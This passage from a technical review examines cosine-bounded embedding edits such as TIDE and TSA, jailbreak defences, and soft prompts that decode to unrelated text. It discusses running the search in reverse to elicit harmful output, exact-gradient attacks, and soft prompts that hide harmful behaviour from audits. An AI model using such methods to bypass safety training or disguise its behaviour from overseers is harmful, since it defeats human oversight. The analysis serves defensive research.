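| Turn every embedding by 25.8° | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Make one embedding ten times longer | 0.77 | 1 |
| Make every embedding ten times longer | 1 | 1 |

The flattened cosine falls when one embedding grows relative to the others, because the flattened vector then points more towards that token's entries. The per-token bound is unaffected by this growth, so neither version is stricter in every case. For an edit that swaps a few words, though, the per-token bound is much stricter.

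With a flattened bound, the number of replaceable tokens also grows with the length of the prompt. The harmful test prompts that Saglam and Kalogerias use have a median length of 17 tokens in the HarmBench benchmark and 126 in WildJailbreak. If all the embeddings had the same norm, κ = 0.2 would let an edit replace up to 13 of the 17 tokens or 100 of the 126. With κ = 0.95, an edit could replace none in the shorter prompt and up to six in the longer one.

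The chat template's rows also count towards the cosine, because Saglam and Kalogerias put the template around the user's words before they compute the matrix. Suppose the template adds five tokens to a 17-token question. An edit that left those five unchanged and replaced the entire question with perpendicular vectors would have a cosine of 5/22, or about 0.23, and would satisfy the bound.

The rule permits these worst cases, but the search is unlikely to find them. Saglam and Kalogerias estimate the gradient by adding random noise to every token, so each step changes all the rows by similar amounts. They write the constraint as a single cosine between two matrices, which suggests that they flatten the matrices, but they don't say so. An attacker with exact gradients could concentrate the change in a few tokens, and the choice between a flattened and a per-token bound would then matter much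 more.

### What a bound on direction leaves open

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so multiplying the prompt matrix by 10 or by 0.01 has no effect on whether it satisfies a cosine bound, flattened or per token. This is harmless for the output of a sentence encoder that scales every vector to length 1, but for token embeddings it would be harmless only if the language model's output didn't depend on their length either.

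Most current language models do so in part. Each layer normalises the token's vector, dividing it by a measure of its size, and computes an update from the result. In the first layer, an embedding and a copy ten times as long therefore give almost the same update. But the model adds this update to the original vector, not the normalised one, so the running total passed from layer to layer, called the residual stream, keeps the scale of the embedding.

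Suppose an embedding has length 1 and the first layer's update is perpendicular to it and also has length 1. Their sum points 45 degrees away from the embedding. If the embedding is ten times longer, the same update turns it by only 5.7 degrees, so the next layer gets a vector that is still mostly the token's embedding. If the embedding is a tenth as long, the update turns it by 84.3 degrees, and the sum is mostly the update. The second layer normalises these sums, but rescaling can't make them equal because they point in different directions. In older designs, embedding length can matter even before the first layer. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding there, so longer embeddings make the information about word order relatively weaker.

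Taking only a few short steps limits the change in length, even though the cosine bound does not. As with PGD in a ball, k steps of size η from X0 end at most k·η away, because neither the nearest-point projection nor the rotation increases the distance to X0.

A cap on ‖Z‖ limits length directly. Bauschke and colleagues show that the nearest point that satisfies both rules is easy to compute by projecting onto the cone first, then shrinking the result if it is too long. With a cap of 4, the earlier example goes from (3, 4) to (3.84, 2.88) and then to (3.2, 2.4), which has length 4. Shrinking first and projecting second gives (3.07, 2.30), which is also allowed but shorter than necessary and further from Z.

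A cap doesn't prevent embeddings from becoming too short, but resetting each embedding to its original length after rotating it does. A cosine bound on each token is then equivalent to a limit on the distance it can move, as it is for vectors of length 1.

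## Cosine-bounded edits that make a model's answers safer

Saglam and Kalogerias use the cosine bound in two methods that edit a prompt's embeddings at test time without changing the model's weights. TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings), from their detoxification paper, is meant to stop text-completion models from continuing a text with insults or slurs. TSA (Test-Time Safety Alignment) applies the same search to chat models and is meant to replace harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime, with harmless ones. Both methods greatly reduce the scores they target. It is much less clear whether the cosine bound contributes to these reductions, or whether the new replies still address what the user asked.

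### The search loop

Starting from the original embeddings X0, TSA runs up to ten rounds of the following search:

1. The model writes a reply to the current prompt matrix X.
2. OpenAI's moderation service scores the reply from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm. The highest of these is the harm score Φ(X). If it is below 0.1, the search stops.
3. The program makes N copies of X, adds different random noise to each, and has the model reply to every copy. The moderation service scores these replies too.
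4. From the N + 1 scores, the program estimates the gradient of the harm score.
5. It takes a step of fixed length η against the estimated gradient.
6. If the cosine between the new matrix and X0 is below κ, it projects the matrix back onto the cone.

TSA returns the lowest-scoring matrix it found. It uses the replies to the noisy copies only to estimate the gradient, and the user never sees them. With N = 8, a full round takes nine replies, which a server can generate in parallel. For prompts that entered the search, it took about 12 seconds on Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and up to 29 seconds on Alibaba's larger Qwen3-14B.

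TIDE uses a different scorer, the Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and stops editing once that probability falls below 0.5. Its pseudocode checks the score only after taking a step, so TIDE edits every prompt at least once, whereas TSA checks first and leaves a prompt unedited if the first reply is already safe enough.

### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

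The searches described earlier compute the gradient exactly, by working backwards through the model. That is impossible here, because the moderation service returns only numbers and nobody outside OpenAI can compute its gradients. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore use a zeroth-order estimate, which requires only the values of the function. They take it from work by the mathematicians Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny:

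g = (1/N) · Σ [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] · U_i

Each U_i is a matrix of the same size as the prompt, filled with independent random numbers of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and μ sets the scale of the noise. U_i gets a positive weight in the sum if adding μU_i raises the harm score and a negative weight if it lowers the score. The magnitude of the weight increases with the size of the change.

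Suppose a prompt has a single token whose embedding is two numbers, its reply scores 0.6, and μ = 0.1. The first noise vector, (1, −1), lowers the score to 0.5, so its weight is −0.1/0.1 = −1 and it contributes (−1, 1). The second, (0.5, 2), raises the score to 0.7, so its weight is 1 and it contributes (0.5, 2). The average of the two contributions is (−0.25, 1.5), or (−0.16, 0.99) when scaled to length 1. A step of length 1.3 in the opposite direction changes the embedding by (0.21, −1.28).

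Averaged over infinitely many noise matrices, the formula gives the exact gradient of a smoothed harm score, which is the average score over a random cloud of prompts around X. With eight matrices, the estimate is extremely rough. Each step is a combination of the N noise matrices, which span a tiny part of a space with T·d dimensions, so the cosine between the step and the true gradient is typically at most about √(N/(T·d)), whatever the scores are. Llama has 4,096 numbers per embedding, so for eight matrices and a prompt of 126 tokens (the median in one of TSA's benchmarks), this limit is √(8/516,096), or about 0.004. A step of length 1.3 therefore typically moves at most about 0.005 along the gradient, and the rest of the step is effectively random.

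The method still works. Saglam and Kalogerias varied N from 1 to 32 and μ from 0.005 to 0.15 and found that neither made much difference on Llama. When they tuned the settings, most configurations with large steps performed about equally well. They conclude that the direction doesn't have to be precise, because most of the Llama prompts that need editing seem to lie close to a broad region of safe replies. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that almost any step of this length is enough, even a random one. Neither paper reports a control that takes random steps of the same length, or one that samples another reply, so it's hard to tell how much the gradient estimate contributes.

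### TIDE and toxic continuations

In the main TIDE experiments, Saglam and Kalogerias had four pretrained models continue the beginning of a text for 20 tokens, three times per prompt. They sampled at a low temperature (0.1), at which a model nearly always picks the token with the highest probability. The hardest test used 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for measuring how often models produce toxic text.

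They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model from the same family predicts the continuation better. A perplexity of 4 means that the larger model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation, before → after | Average worst toxicity score, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | Average number of steps |
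| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% → 0.3% | 0.591 → 0.156 | 4.13 → 5.53 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 58.8% → 0.2% | 0.547 → 0.151 | 3.36 → 4.57 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% → 0.3% | 0.341 → 0.144 | 4.28 → 4.20 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% → 6.0% | 0.572 → 0.184 | 3.54 → 5.21 | 3.15 |

Perplexity rose by about a third on GPT-2 and Gemma and by almost half on Llama. Even a harmless edit should raise it somewhat, because at low temperature the unedited model already writes close to its most likely continuation, and a different one will usually be less predictable. On BOLD, a benchmark of 23,679 prompts that rarely lead to toxic text, the search took about one step per prompt and perplexity hardly changed (from 3.79 to 3.77 on Llama), so a single step seems to do little harm to fluency. The increase can be much larger at a temperature of 1.0, where GPT-2's perplexity rose from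 7.66 to 13.98, above that of every competing method in the comparison.

The most informative competitor is RAD (reward-augmented decoding), which uses a trained scoring model to make tokens that lead to toxic text less likely. At a similar perplexity, RAD's average worst toxicity score is 0.209 on GPT-2, against TIDE's 0.156, and 0.194 on Llama, against 0.184. However, TIDE had an advantage because it searched with the same scorer that graded the results. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge this and regraded the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity scorer. TIDE makes text less toxic by both scorers, but under Detoxify its lead over RAD shrank from 0.053 to 0.007 on GPT-2 and from 0.010 to 0.004 on Llama, while remaining clear on Gemma and Qwen.

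The detoxification paper also contains the only direct test of the cosine bound. Saglam and Kalogerias set κ to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-4B, keeping all other settings fixed. They describe the trend as close to monotonic, with a higher κ giving more fluent but more toxic continuations. They attribute this to a strict bound keeping the embeddings near the original, so that the text stays near what the unedited model would have written.

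So κ controls how much the edit can change the model's behaviour, at least at the higher settings. The experiment can't show which value of κ preserves meaning, because it measured only toxicity and fluency, and a bound tight enough to block the edit would score perfectly on fidelity. Saglam and Kalogerias chose 0.2 for all four models. They kept that value for all five models in TSA, where they tuned only the noise scale and the step length.

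### TSA and harmful answers

TSA's task is harder because a harmful answer can be polite and contain no offensive words. Saglam and Kalogerias tested it on five chat models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. From WildJailbreak, they used 2,000 harmful requests disguised, for example, as role play or fiction, and 210 benign prompts with similar framing. They also used 400 direct harmful requests from HarmBench. Each model generated three 128-token replies to every prompt. The table gives the number of prompts whose replies OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful. OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold for flagging.

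| Model | Flagged out of 2,000 (WildJailbreak), before → after | Flagged out of 400 (HarmBench), before → after | Average number of steps (WildJailbreak) | Step length η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 5.7 | 1.75 |

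The step counts cover only prompts that entered the search. On Llama, 218 of the 2,000 prompts did, so about nine in ten passed through unedited.

Gemma is the exception. Its flagged answers fell by 79%, and the worst remaining one still scored 0.844. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's small embeddings (1,152 numbers) may leave too little room inside the cone for a safe direction, or that its safety training may be too weak for any nearby embedding to produce a harmless answer. They say TSA amplifies a model's existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

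On Llama they also ran three other defences that work at the time of use:

- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly changes 10% of the characters in each, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether to comply.
- AdaSteer adds vectors to the model's internal activations. It derives them from 256 pairs of harmful and benign prompts and adjusts their strength to each input.
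- RESTA, which Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, introduced, adds random noise to the embeddings of ten copies. The copies vote on each of the first few tokens of the reply, and the model then completes it from the original prompt.

| Defence on Llama 3.1-8B | Flagged out of 2,000 (WildJailbreak) | Mean harm score (WildJailbreak) | Flagged out of 400 (HarmBench) |
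| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 218 | 0.106 | 17 |
| SmoothLLM | 122 | 0.068 | 13 |
| AdaSteer | 85 | 0.057 | 22 |
| RESTA | 199 | 0.098 | 25 |
| TSA | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |

AdaSteer and RESTA did worse on HarmBench than no defence. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that SmoothLLM and RESTA rely on attacks being fragile. Both defences disrupt strings of characters that an attacker has optimised and appended to a request, and a direct question contains no such string.

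A larger limitation of the comparison is that only TSA uses the moderation service. With the same access, a simple filter could eliminate flagged answers by replacing every reply that scores 0.1 or more with a fixed refusal, provided the refusal itself scores low. TSA also stops only when the score falls below 0.1, so its low final scores are partly due to its stopping rule. To improve on such a filter, TSA would have to produce better replies, for instance ones that answer the acceptable part of a request.

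### Can a threshold of 0.2 take effect?

Neither paper states how often a search left the cone and had to be projected back. Their published settings are enough to calculate when this could happen. With κ = 0.2, the side of the cone is at least 0.98·‖X0‖ away from X0, so the projection can only take effect after k steps of length η if

k·η > 0.98·‖X0‖

For T tokens with a typical (root-mean-square) embedding length of ℓ, ‖X0‖ is ℓ·√T. An average TSA search on Llama takes one step of 1.3, so it could leave the cone only if ‖X0‖ were below 1.33. For the median WildJailbreak prompt, with 126 tokens, this requires an embedding length below 0.12. For the median HarmBench prompt, with 17 tokens, the limit is 0.32. (The chat template's tokens add to ‖X0‖, so the true limits are lower still.)

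Saglam and Kalogerias used each model's mean embedding length to scale TIDE's settings, but they don't report these lengths. For other models, *Mapping the semantic void* found that GPT embeddings form a thin shell with a mean radius of about 2, and *Traveling Words* (2023) gives a mean length of 3.959 for a model with 768-dimensional embeddings. With a mean length of 2, the embedding matrix of a 126-token prompt has length 22.4. The search would have to cover 22.0 to reach the side of the cone, which takes 17 steps of 1.3 in a straight line, and TSA stops after ten. Llama's embeddings may be shorter, but a single step would reach the side of the cone only if they were about 17 times shorter than 2.

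Even this is generous, since it assumes that every step heads straight for the nearest point on the side. As calculated above, the steps are almost random, and in so many dimensions a random step is nearly perpendicular to X0 and to the steps before it. A matrix that moves perpendicular to X0 has to travel √(1 − κ²)/κ times the length of X0 before it leaves the cone. The two distances are close for strict thresholds and far apart for loose ones:

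| κ | Shortest distance to the side of the cone, as a multiple of ‖X0‖ | Distance when moving perpendicular to X0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 4.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | never reached |

By this estimate, one step of 1.3 on Llama would leave the cone only if the whole prompt matrix had a length below 0.27. The bound at κ = 0.2 therefore very probably had no effect on Llama in TSA.

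For Gemma, ten mutually perpendicular steps of 1.75 move the prompt a distance of √10 · 1.75 = 5.5, which is enough to leave the cone only if ‖X0‖ is below 1.13, or about 0.10 per token for a 126-token prompt. Unless Gemma's embeddings are that short, the cone didn't stop the search, so weak safety training is the more plausible of the two proposed reasons.

In TIDE's ablation, the higher thresholds changed the results, so they must have taken effect on at least some prompts. That fits the table, since at κ = 0.95 a prompt has to move by only about a third of its length to reach the bound. The results at 0.95 therefore aren't evidence that a bound of 0.2 constrains anything. At 0.2, the edit probably stays small mainly because of early stopping and the fixed step length.

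### The noise is larger than the edit

The random noise moves the prompt much further than the steps do, and no projection applies to it. A noise vector with d entries and scale μ has a typical length of μ·√d. For Llama in TSA, this is 0.1 · 64 = 6.4 per token, or about 72 over 126 tokens, which is 55 times the length of the step that the noise helps to choose. If Llama's embeddings are shorter than about 1.3, a typical noisy copy lies outside the cone meant to keep prompts faithful to the original. If their length is 2, the copy lies inside, with a cosine of 0.30.

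*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much noise a model can tolerate. Butt and colleagues trained models, including Llama 3.1-8B, to reason with noisy embeddings in place of ordinary tokens. Their standard noise was about a third as large as the embeddings, and training still worked when the two were equally large. Noise of 6.4 per token would be within that range only if Llama's embeddings had a length of at least 6.4. Butt and colleagues' models could also adapt to the noise during training, which a model in TSA can't do.

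If the noise overwhelms the prompt, the model may be replying to near-gibberish, so its reply will probably be harmless. All eight copies then score near 0, and every difference in the formula is about −Φ(X). The estimate becomes −Φ(X)/μ times the average of the noise matrices, which is a random direction. This conjecture might explain why N matters so little on Llama, but it fits some of the other models less well, such as GPT-OSS, where the noise is only about 0.5 per token.

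The theory behind the estimate guarantees only that the smoothed score differs from the real one by at most L·μ·√(T·d), where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change with distance. If one step of 1.3 lowers the score by 0.3, then L is at least 0.23, and the guarantee allows an error of about 17 in a score that runs from 0 to 1. Saglam and Kalogerias say they can't verify the theory's conditions for a black-box scorer, and they rely on the experiments instead.

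### What the experiments measured about meaning

Saglam and Kalogerias give several reasons to think the edits preserve the user's request. The cosine constraint is meant to preserve fidelity to the original prompt, and early stopping prevents unnecessary edits. The search isn't designed to favor refusals, so the model's reply can take any form. The edited embeddings still decode to the original tokens. On the benign prompts, harm scores didn't rise for any model.

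None of this tests whether a reply addresses the request. The moderation score measures how harmful the text is, and the TSA paper notes that a refusal can score high if it repeats the harmful request, while a substantive but harmless answer scores low. An off-topic reply would also score low. If a user asks how to build a weapon, a clear refusal and an explanation of the relevant law might both be good replies, but a cake recipe would suggest that the edit had destroyed the meaning of the question. TSA's results could count all three as equally successful. Perplexity, which only the TIDE paper reports, can catch garbled text, but it is a weak test of relevance because fluent text on the wrong subject can still be fairly predictable.

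The benign prompts can't fill this gap. On Llama, their replies had an average harm score of 0.017 before any editing, and the moderation service flagged one of the 210 prompts. For most prompts, the reply already scored below 0.1, so TSA returned the embeddings unchanged. This is useful in practice because an ordinary user would rarely notice the system. But we learn little about legitimate requests whose answers score above 0.1, such as a violent scene for a novel or advice for the parent of a teenager who self-harms, because the benign set contains few of them. A change of meaning would do the most damage in those cases.

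TIDE offers slightly more evidence because it edits every prompt. Its stable perplexity on BOLD suggests that one step leaves ordinary text fluent, but doesn't show that the continuation still fits the opening.

Hase and colleagues did measure usefulness when they tested RESTA. They used AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares replies with those of a reference model, and IFEval, which automatically checks whether replies follow explicit instructions. The results for Vicuna-13B, an older open chat model, under the GCG attack were:

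| Defence | Successful attacks | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, noise scale 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, noise scale 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

SmoothLLM and RESTA look about equally good at resisting attacks, but SmoothLLM cuts the AlpacaEval win rate by more than half. A comparison based only on harm scores, like the one for TSA, would not show this kind of difference.

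These RESTA runs also suggest that changes in an embedding's length, which a cosine bound ignores, can matter in practice. The noise changed only the length of each embedding, unless it was strong enough to reverse the vector. Yet at the higher noise level the model followed instructions correctly about 40% less often, although the voting procedure may have caused part of that loss.

Usefulness tests of this kind would need to be adapted for TSA, which leaves most ordinary prompts unchanged, so the informative cases are the prompts it edits. People or a judge model could read each original request with the new reply and decide whether the reply answers the request, refuses it, or is unrelated to it. They could then compare the results with those of the simple filter.

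### Running the search in reverse

A method that lowers a harm score by stepping against the estimated gradient might also raise it by stepping along the gradient. Saglam and Kalogerias report trying this in earlier experiments and getting no meaningfully harmful output, though they give no figures. They suggest two reasons. First, a safety-trained model's normal replies already score close to 0, so the noisy copies hardly differ in score and the estimate contains no usable signal. Second, they think safety training creates a broad region of refusals around such prompts, and that small random noise cannot reach the narrow regions where the model complies.

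Their result is only weak evidence that the surrounding embeddings are safe, because it depends heavily on the search method. Someone with the model's weights can compute exact gradients, as Xhonneux and colleagues do in training, and aim for a target such as the opening words of a compliant answer. This works even when every harm score is near 0. The noise in the reversed search also may not have been small, if it was similar to the 6.4 per token that TSA uses on Llama.

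Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that reversing TIDE's search is an obvious way to misuse it. They expect little harm because the models involved only complete text, and a toxic continuation would be of little use to an attacker.

If they are right that harmful replies occupy narrow regions and safe ones a broad region, this could also explain TSA's success on Llama. A random step will usually leave a narrow region but stay inside a broad one. The search would then work well at turning harmful replies into safe ones and fail at the reverse, even if its gradient estimates were almost pure noise.

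## What it shows when edited vectors still decode to the same words

TIDE and TSA edit vectors, so to check whether the words have changed as well, one can convert each edited vector back to its nearest token. Saglam and Kalogerias recovered the original tokens exactly for every prompt and every trial of TIDE, and they report the same for TSA. They call such changes sub-lexical, meaning that the vector has moved but its nearest token is still the original one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any edit of that length would pass this test, and edits that pass it can completely change what a prompt does. The result therefore doesn't show that the edits are small or that they preserve the prompt's meaning.

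### Projecting onto real tokens

The usual way to decode a vector x is to compare it with the embedding e_v of every token v in the vocabulary and pick the closest:

token(x) = the v that minimises ‖x − e_v‖

A prompt matrix needs one such search per row. Some papers instead pick the token with the highest dot product, which favours long embeddings. Llama 3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, so each search takes about 524 million multiplications, about a fifteenth of the roughly 8 billion the model uses to process one token.

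An attack that must return to real words after every step has to search for the nearest token each time. *K-PGD* speeds up this search by sorting the vocabulary into clusters in advance. At each step, the program compares the vector with the centre of every cluster and searches only the few closest clusters. With 128,000 tokens in 1,024 equal clusters, searching four clusters takes 1,024 + 4·125 = 1,524 comparisons instead of 128,000. The program misses the nearest token if that token is in a cluster it didn't search.

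In tests on GPT-2, clustering shortened the average time per step for seven of eleven cluster counts and lengthened it for four. But the times for ordinary projection, which uses no clusters, ranged from 0.09 to 1.14 seconds across the same tests, so the measurements are too noisy to show how much time clustering saves.

### The cell of a token

A token's cell, also called its Voronoi cell, is the set of points nearer to that token's embedding than to any other embedding. A prompt decodes to its original tokens if every row of the matrix lies in the cell of its original token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that one text can correspond to several combinations of cells, since different token sequences can spell the same text.

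Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). The first token's cell contains every point whose first coordinate is below 1 and whose second is below 2. It includes (0.9, 1.9), but also (−100, −100), because the cell is unbounded on that side. Every cell also contains a ball around its token, with a radius of half the distance to the nearest other token. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses this ball to prove that infinitely many vectors decode to each token under any distance metric.

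Saglam and Kalogerias attribute their finding to the edits being small compared with each token's cell, the region of vectors that decode to that token. The cells are large because a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens fills a space of 1,152 or more dimensions very sparsely. This explanation is probably right, but the larger a cell is, the less we learn from a vector staying inside it.

### How far a vector can move

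Let e_i be the embedding of the original token, e_j that of another token, and δ the perturbation. The original token stays nearest as long as

‖δ‖² < ‖δ − (e_j − e_i)‖²

Expanding the right-hand side and cancelling ‖δ‖² gives

δ · (e_j − e_i) < ½ ‖e_j − e_i‖²

for every other token j. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove this condition in a study of how to hide private details in text. It limits only the component of δ that points from the original token towards another one, which must be less than half the distance between them. In the example above, δ = (0.9, −50) leaves the first token unchanged, while the much shorter δ = (1.1, 0) changes it.

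As noted earlier, a random change is nearly perpendicular to any given direction: if δ has length L and d = 4,096, its component is typically about L/64. With 128,000 other tokens, a few directions will match δ better by chance, but the largest component is still only about

√(2 · ln 128,000) / 64 · L ≈ 0.076L

If the nearest other token is at distance D, the decoded token can't change until this component reaches D/2, which happens at L ≈ 6.6D. The same formula gives the following figures for other vocabularies:

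| Embeddings | Dimensions | Vocabulary | Largest component of a random δ towards another token | Random movement that leaves the token unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe word vectors | 300 | 400,000 | 0.29L | 1.7D |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 50,257 | 0.13L | 3.8D |
| gpt-oss | 2,880 | 201,088 | 0.092L | 5.4D |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4,096 | about 128,000 | 0.076L | 6.6D |

If the distance from a Llama embedding to the nearest other token equals the embedding's length, the vector can move 6.6 times that length and still decode to the same token. Its cosine with the original would then be about 0.15, below TSA's limit of 0.2. An edit could therefore violate even this very loose bound and still pass the decoding test.

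The calculation assumes that decoding uses ordinary distance and that the direction of δ has no special relation to the token embeddings. It holds however the tokens are arranged, because clustering them in similar directions only makes the largest component smaller. The figure of 0.076 is a typical value, but Asghar and colleagues prove that the chance of any component exceeding 0.094L is below 0.4%.

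The distance D matters more. A token with a near-duplicate, perhaps a capitalised version of the same word, might have a neighbour at only a tenth of its length. A random edit could then move it by only 0.66 times its length before it decoded to a different token. An edit aimed straight at another token needs to cover only D/2, about 13 times less than a random edit. The decoding test can therefore detect edits that turn one word into another, but it misses almost all others.

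TSA's edits are far below these limits. On Llama, the usual single step of 1.3 moves each vector in a 126-token prompt by about 0.12. The largest component of that movement towards another token is about 0.009, so the decoded token could change only if another token were within 0.018 of the original (0.048 for a 17-token prompt). The steps are close to random, as calculated earlier, so the formula should apply. Unless Llama's tokens are that close together, random noise of the same length would have decoded to the original words just as reliably.

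Even the noisy copies that TSA uses to estimate its gradient might decode to the same words. The noise moves each Llama vector by about 6.4, which would leave a token unchanged as long as no other token is within about 0.97. If noise of that size makes the prompt nearly gibberish to the model, the decoded text would not show it. The same problem weakens Hou and colleagues' evidence for a trust region, which also relied on decoding.

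Decoding may give little early warning that a vector has moved, because words can turn into something unrelated without first turning into synonyms. Asghar and colleagues tested a privacy method that relies on words changing into similar ones. It adds random noise to each word's vector and replaces the word with the nearest one in the vocabulary. Across 5,000 words and many noise levels, it seldom returned any of the word's 100 nearest neighbours. It nearly always returned either the original word or a distant one, such as "evanston" for "depression".

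An edited vector can still decode to the same word because the word's nearest neighbour is far away. The next few hundred neighbours are only slightly further, so noise strong enough to change the decoded word can move the vector almost anywhere. Asghar and colleagues compare adding noise to moving a resident of Hawaii to a random nearby point, which will usually be in the ocean, with Hawaii still the nearest US state. They used word vectors with at most 300 dimensions, but the effect grew with the number of dimensions, so it is likely to be at least as strong for token embeddings.

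### Prompts that decode to unrelated text

TSA's results show that a model can react very differently to two points in the same cells. Khashabi and colleagues tested how far this can go by trying to train soft prompts that solve one task but decode to a completely unrelated text. Soft prompts are vectors placed next to the input and trained to make a model perform a task, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

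They used GPT-2 Large and five text-classification tasks. As targets they chose 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of training text. Each soft prompt started at the embeddings of its target text. Over 2,000 training steps, the program then minimised

task loss + 0.01 · (squared distance from the target text's embeddings / number of tokens)

For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length without the distance term. They also repeated the experiment with five correct descriptions of each task.

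| Task | Accuracy without the distance term | Accuracy with an unrelated target text | Relative loss | Word overlap between decoded and target text | Relative loss with a true description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% | 1.4% |
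| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Type of answer a question asks for | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% | 0.5% |

The average loss was about 1.5% whether the soft prompt was kept close to a correct description of the task or to an irrelevant sentence, so the decoded text revealed almost nothing about what the soft prompt did.

The decoding wasn't always exact. An overlap of 94% usually means one wrong word, which could hint at the task. In one prompt for grading film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep". But such hints can't explain the result, because prompts that decoded perfectly also worked. One decoded to a line of C++ code and graded film reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as the average without any constraint.

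The overlap fell below 60% for prompts of four tokens but was nearly perfect for those of 14 or more, with little loss of accuracy. On the simpler film-review task, the accuracy loss shrank from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% for the largest. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deep networks can turn small differences in input into large differences in output, so even a small region of vectors that decode to the same words can produce many behaviours.

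This 2021 experiment on small models shows what the cells contain, not that a short search will find such points. Khashabi and colleagues took 2,000 steps with exact gradients, whereas TSA usually takes one or two very rough ones. But the experiment does rule out decoding as a way to audit a soft prompt. In the paper's example, a company sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt could discriminate against a minority while decoding to a harmless description, which the company could show to its customers.

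### Going back to real words

Replacing each of TSA's edited vectors with its nearest token restores the original prompt, and with it the original harmful reply. An operator whose server accepts precomputed embeddings could use the same projection to block every edit too small to change a token, whether from an attacker or a defender.

Optimised vectors that end up in other cells also usually lose their effect when they are replaced with the nearest token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) found that a vector optimised to disrupt a reasoning model stopped working after this replacement, because the token's embedding was too far from the vector to preserve the effect. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes measuring how faithful a decoded text is by comparing the model's performance with the soft prompt to its performance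 with the text. A smaller gap means a more faithful text.

A search can also take the projection into account from the start. PEZ, a method from the same paper, keeps a continuous vector but computes each gradient at the nearest real token, then applies it to the continuous vector. The word changes only when the vector leaves its cell, which may take many steps, but the final text consists of tokens that the search has tested.

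Khashabi and colleagues' result shows that the nearest tokens are a poor way to read soft prompts, which may still contain readable information. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) took this result as given. Working with the newer Llama 3.1-8B, they trained a second copy of the model to translate soft prompts into instructions, using soft prompts for 539 tasks, each paired with the task's written instruction.

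On new tasks, the soft prompts scored about 0.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. The translated instructions scored 0.22, or 32% of that, and an earlier translation method reached 13%. The original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so much of this gap probably isn't due to bad translation. The soft prompts seem to do something that an ordinary task description doesn't, such as fixing the exact form of the answer. Some translations were wrong, though. The translator described a soft prompt for grading film reviews as a way to sort messages into invitations, retweets and information.

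The nearest tokens are also sometimes informative. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that the five tokens nearest to a trained vector tended to have related meanings. If a vector started at the name of a category, that name was often still nearby after training. Large cells could explain why the name stayed nearby even if the vector's function had changed completely, but not why category names also turned up near vectors that started at random points.

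For models that process both images and text, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token kept most of the improvement. That training didn't push the vectors towards a misleading text, whereas Khashabi and colleagues' distance term did. Nearest tokens may therefore be more useful for reading vectors that nobody has tried to disguise, although Zhang and colleagues' failed replacement shows that this isn't reliable.

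Restricting an edit to real tokens lets people read the prompt the model receives, but they may still misjudge its effect. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task but still raise models' accuracy on mathematics, stories and factual questions. The gains depend on the combination of model, benchmark and prompt.

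## How the radius in adversarial training trades robustness against usefulness

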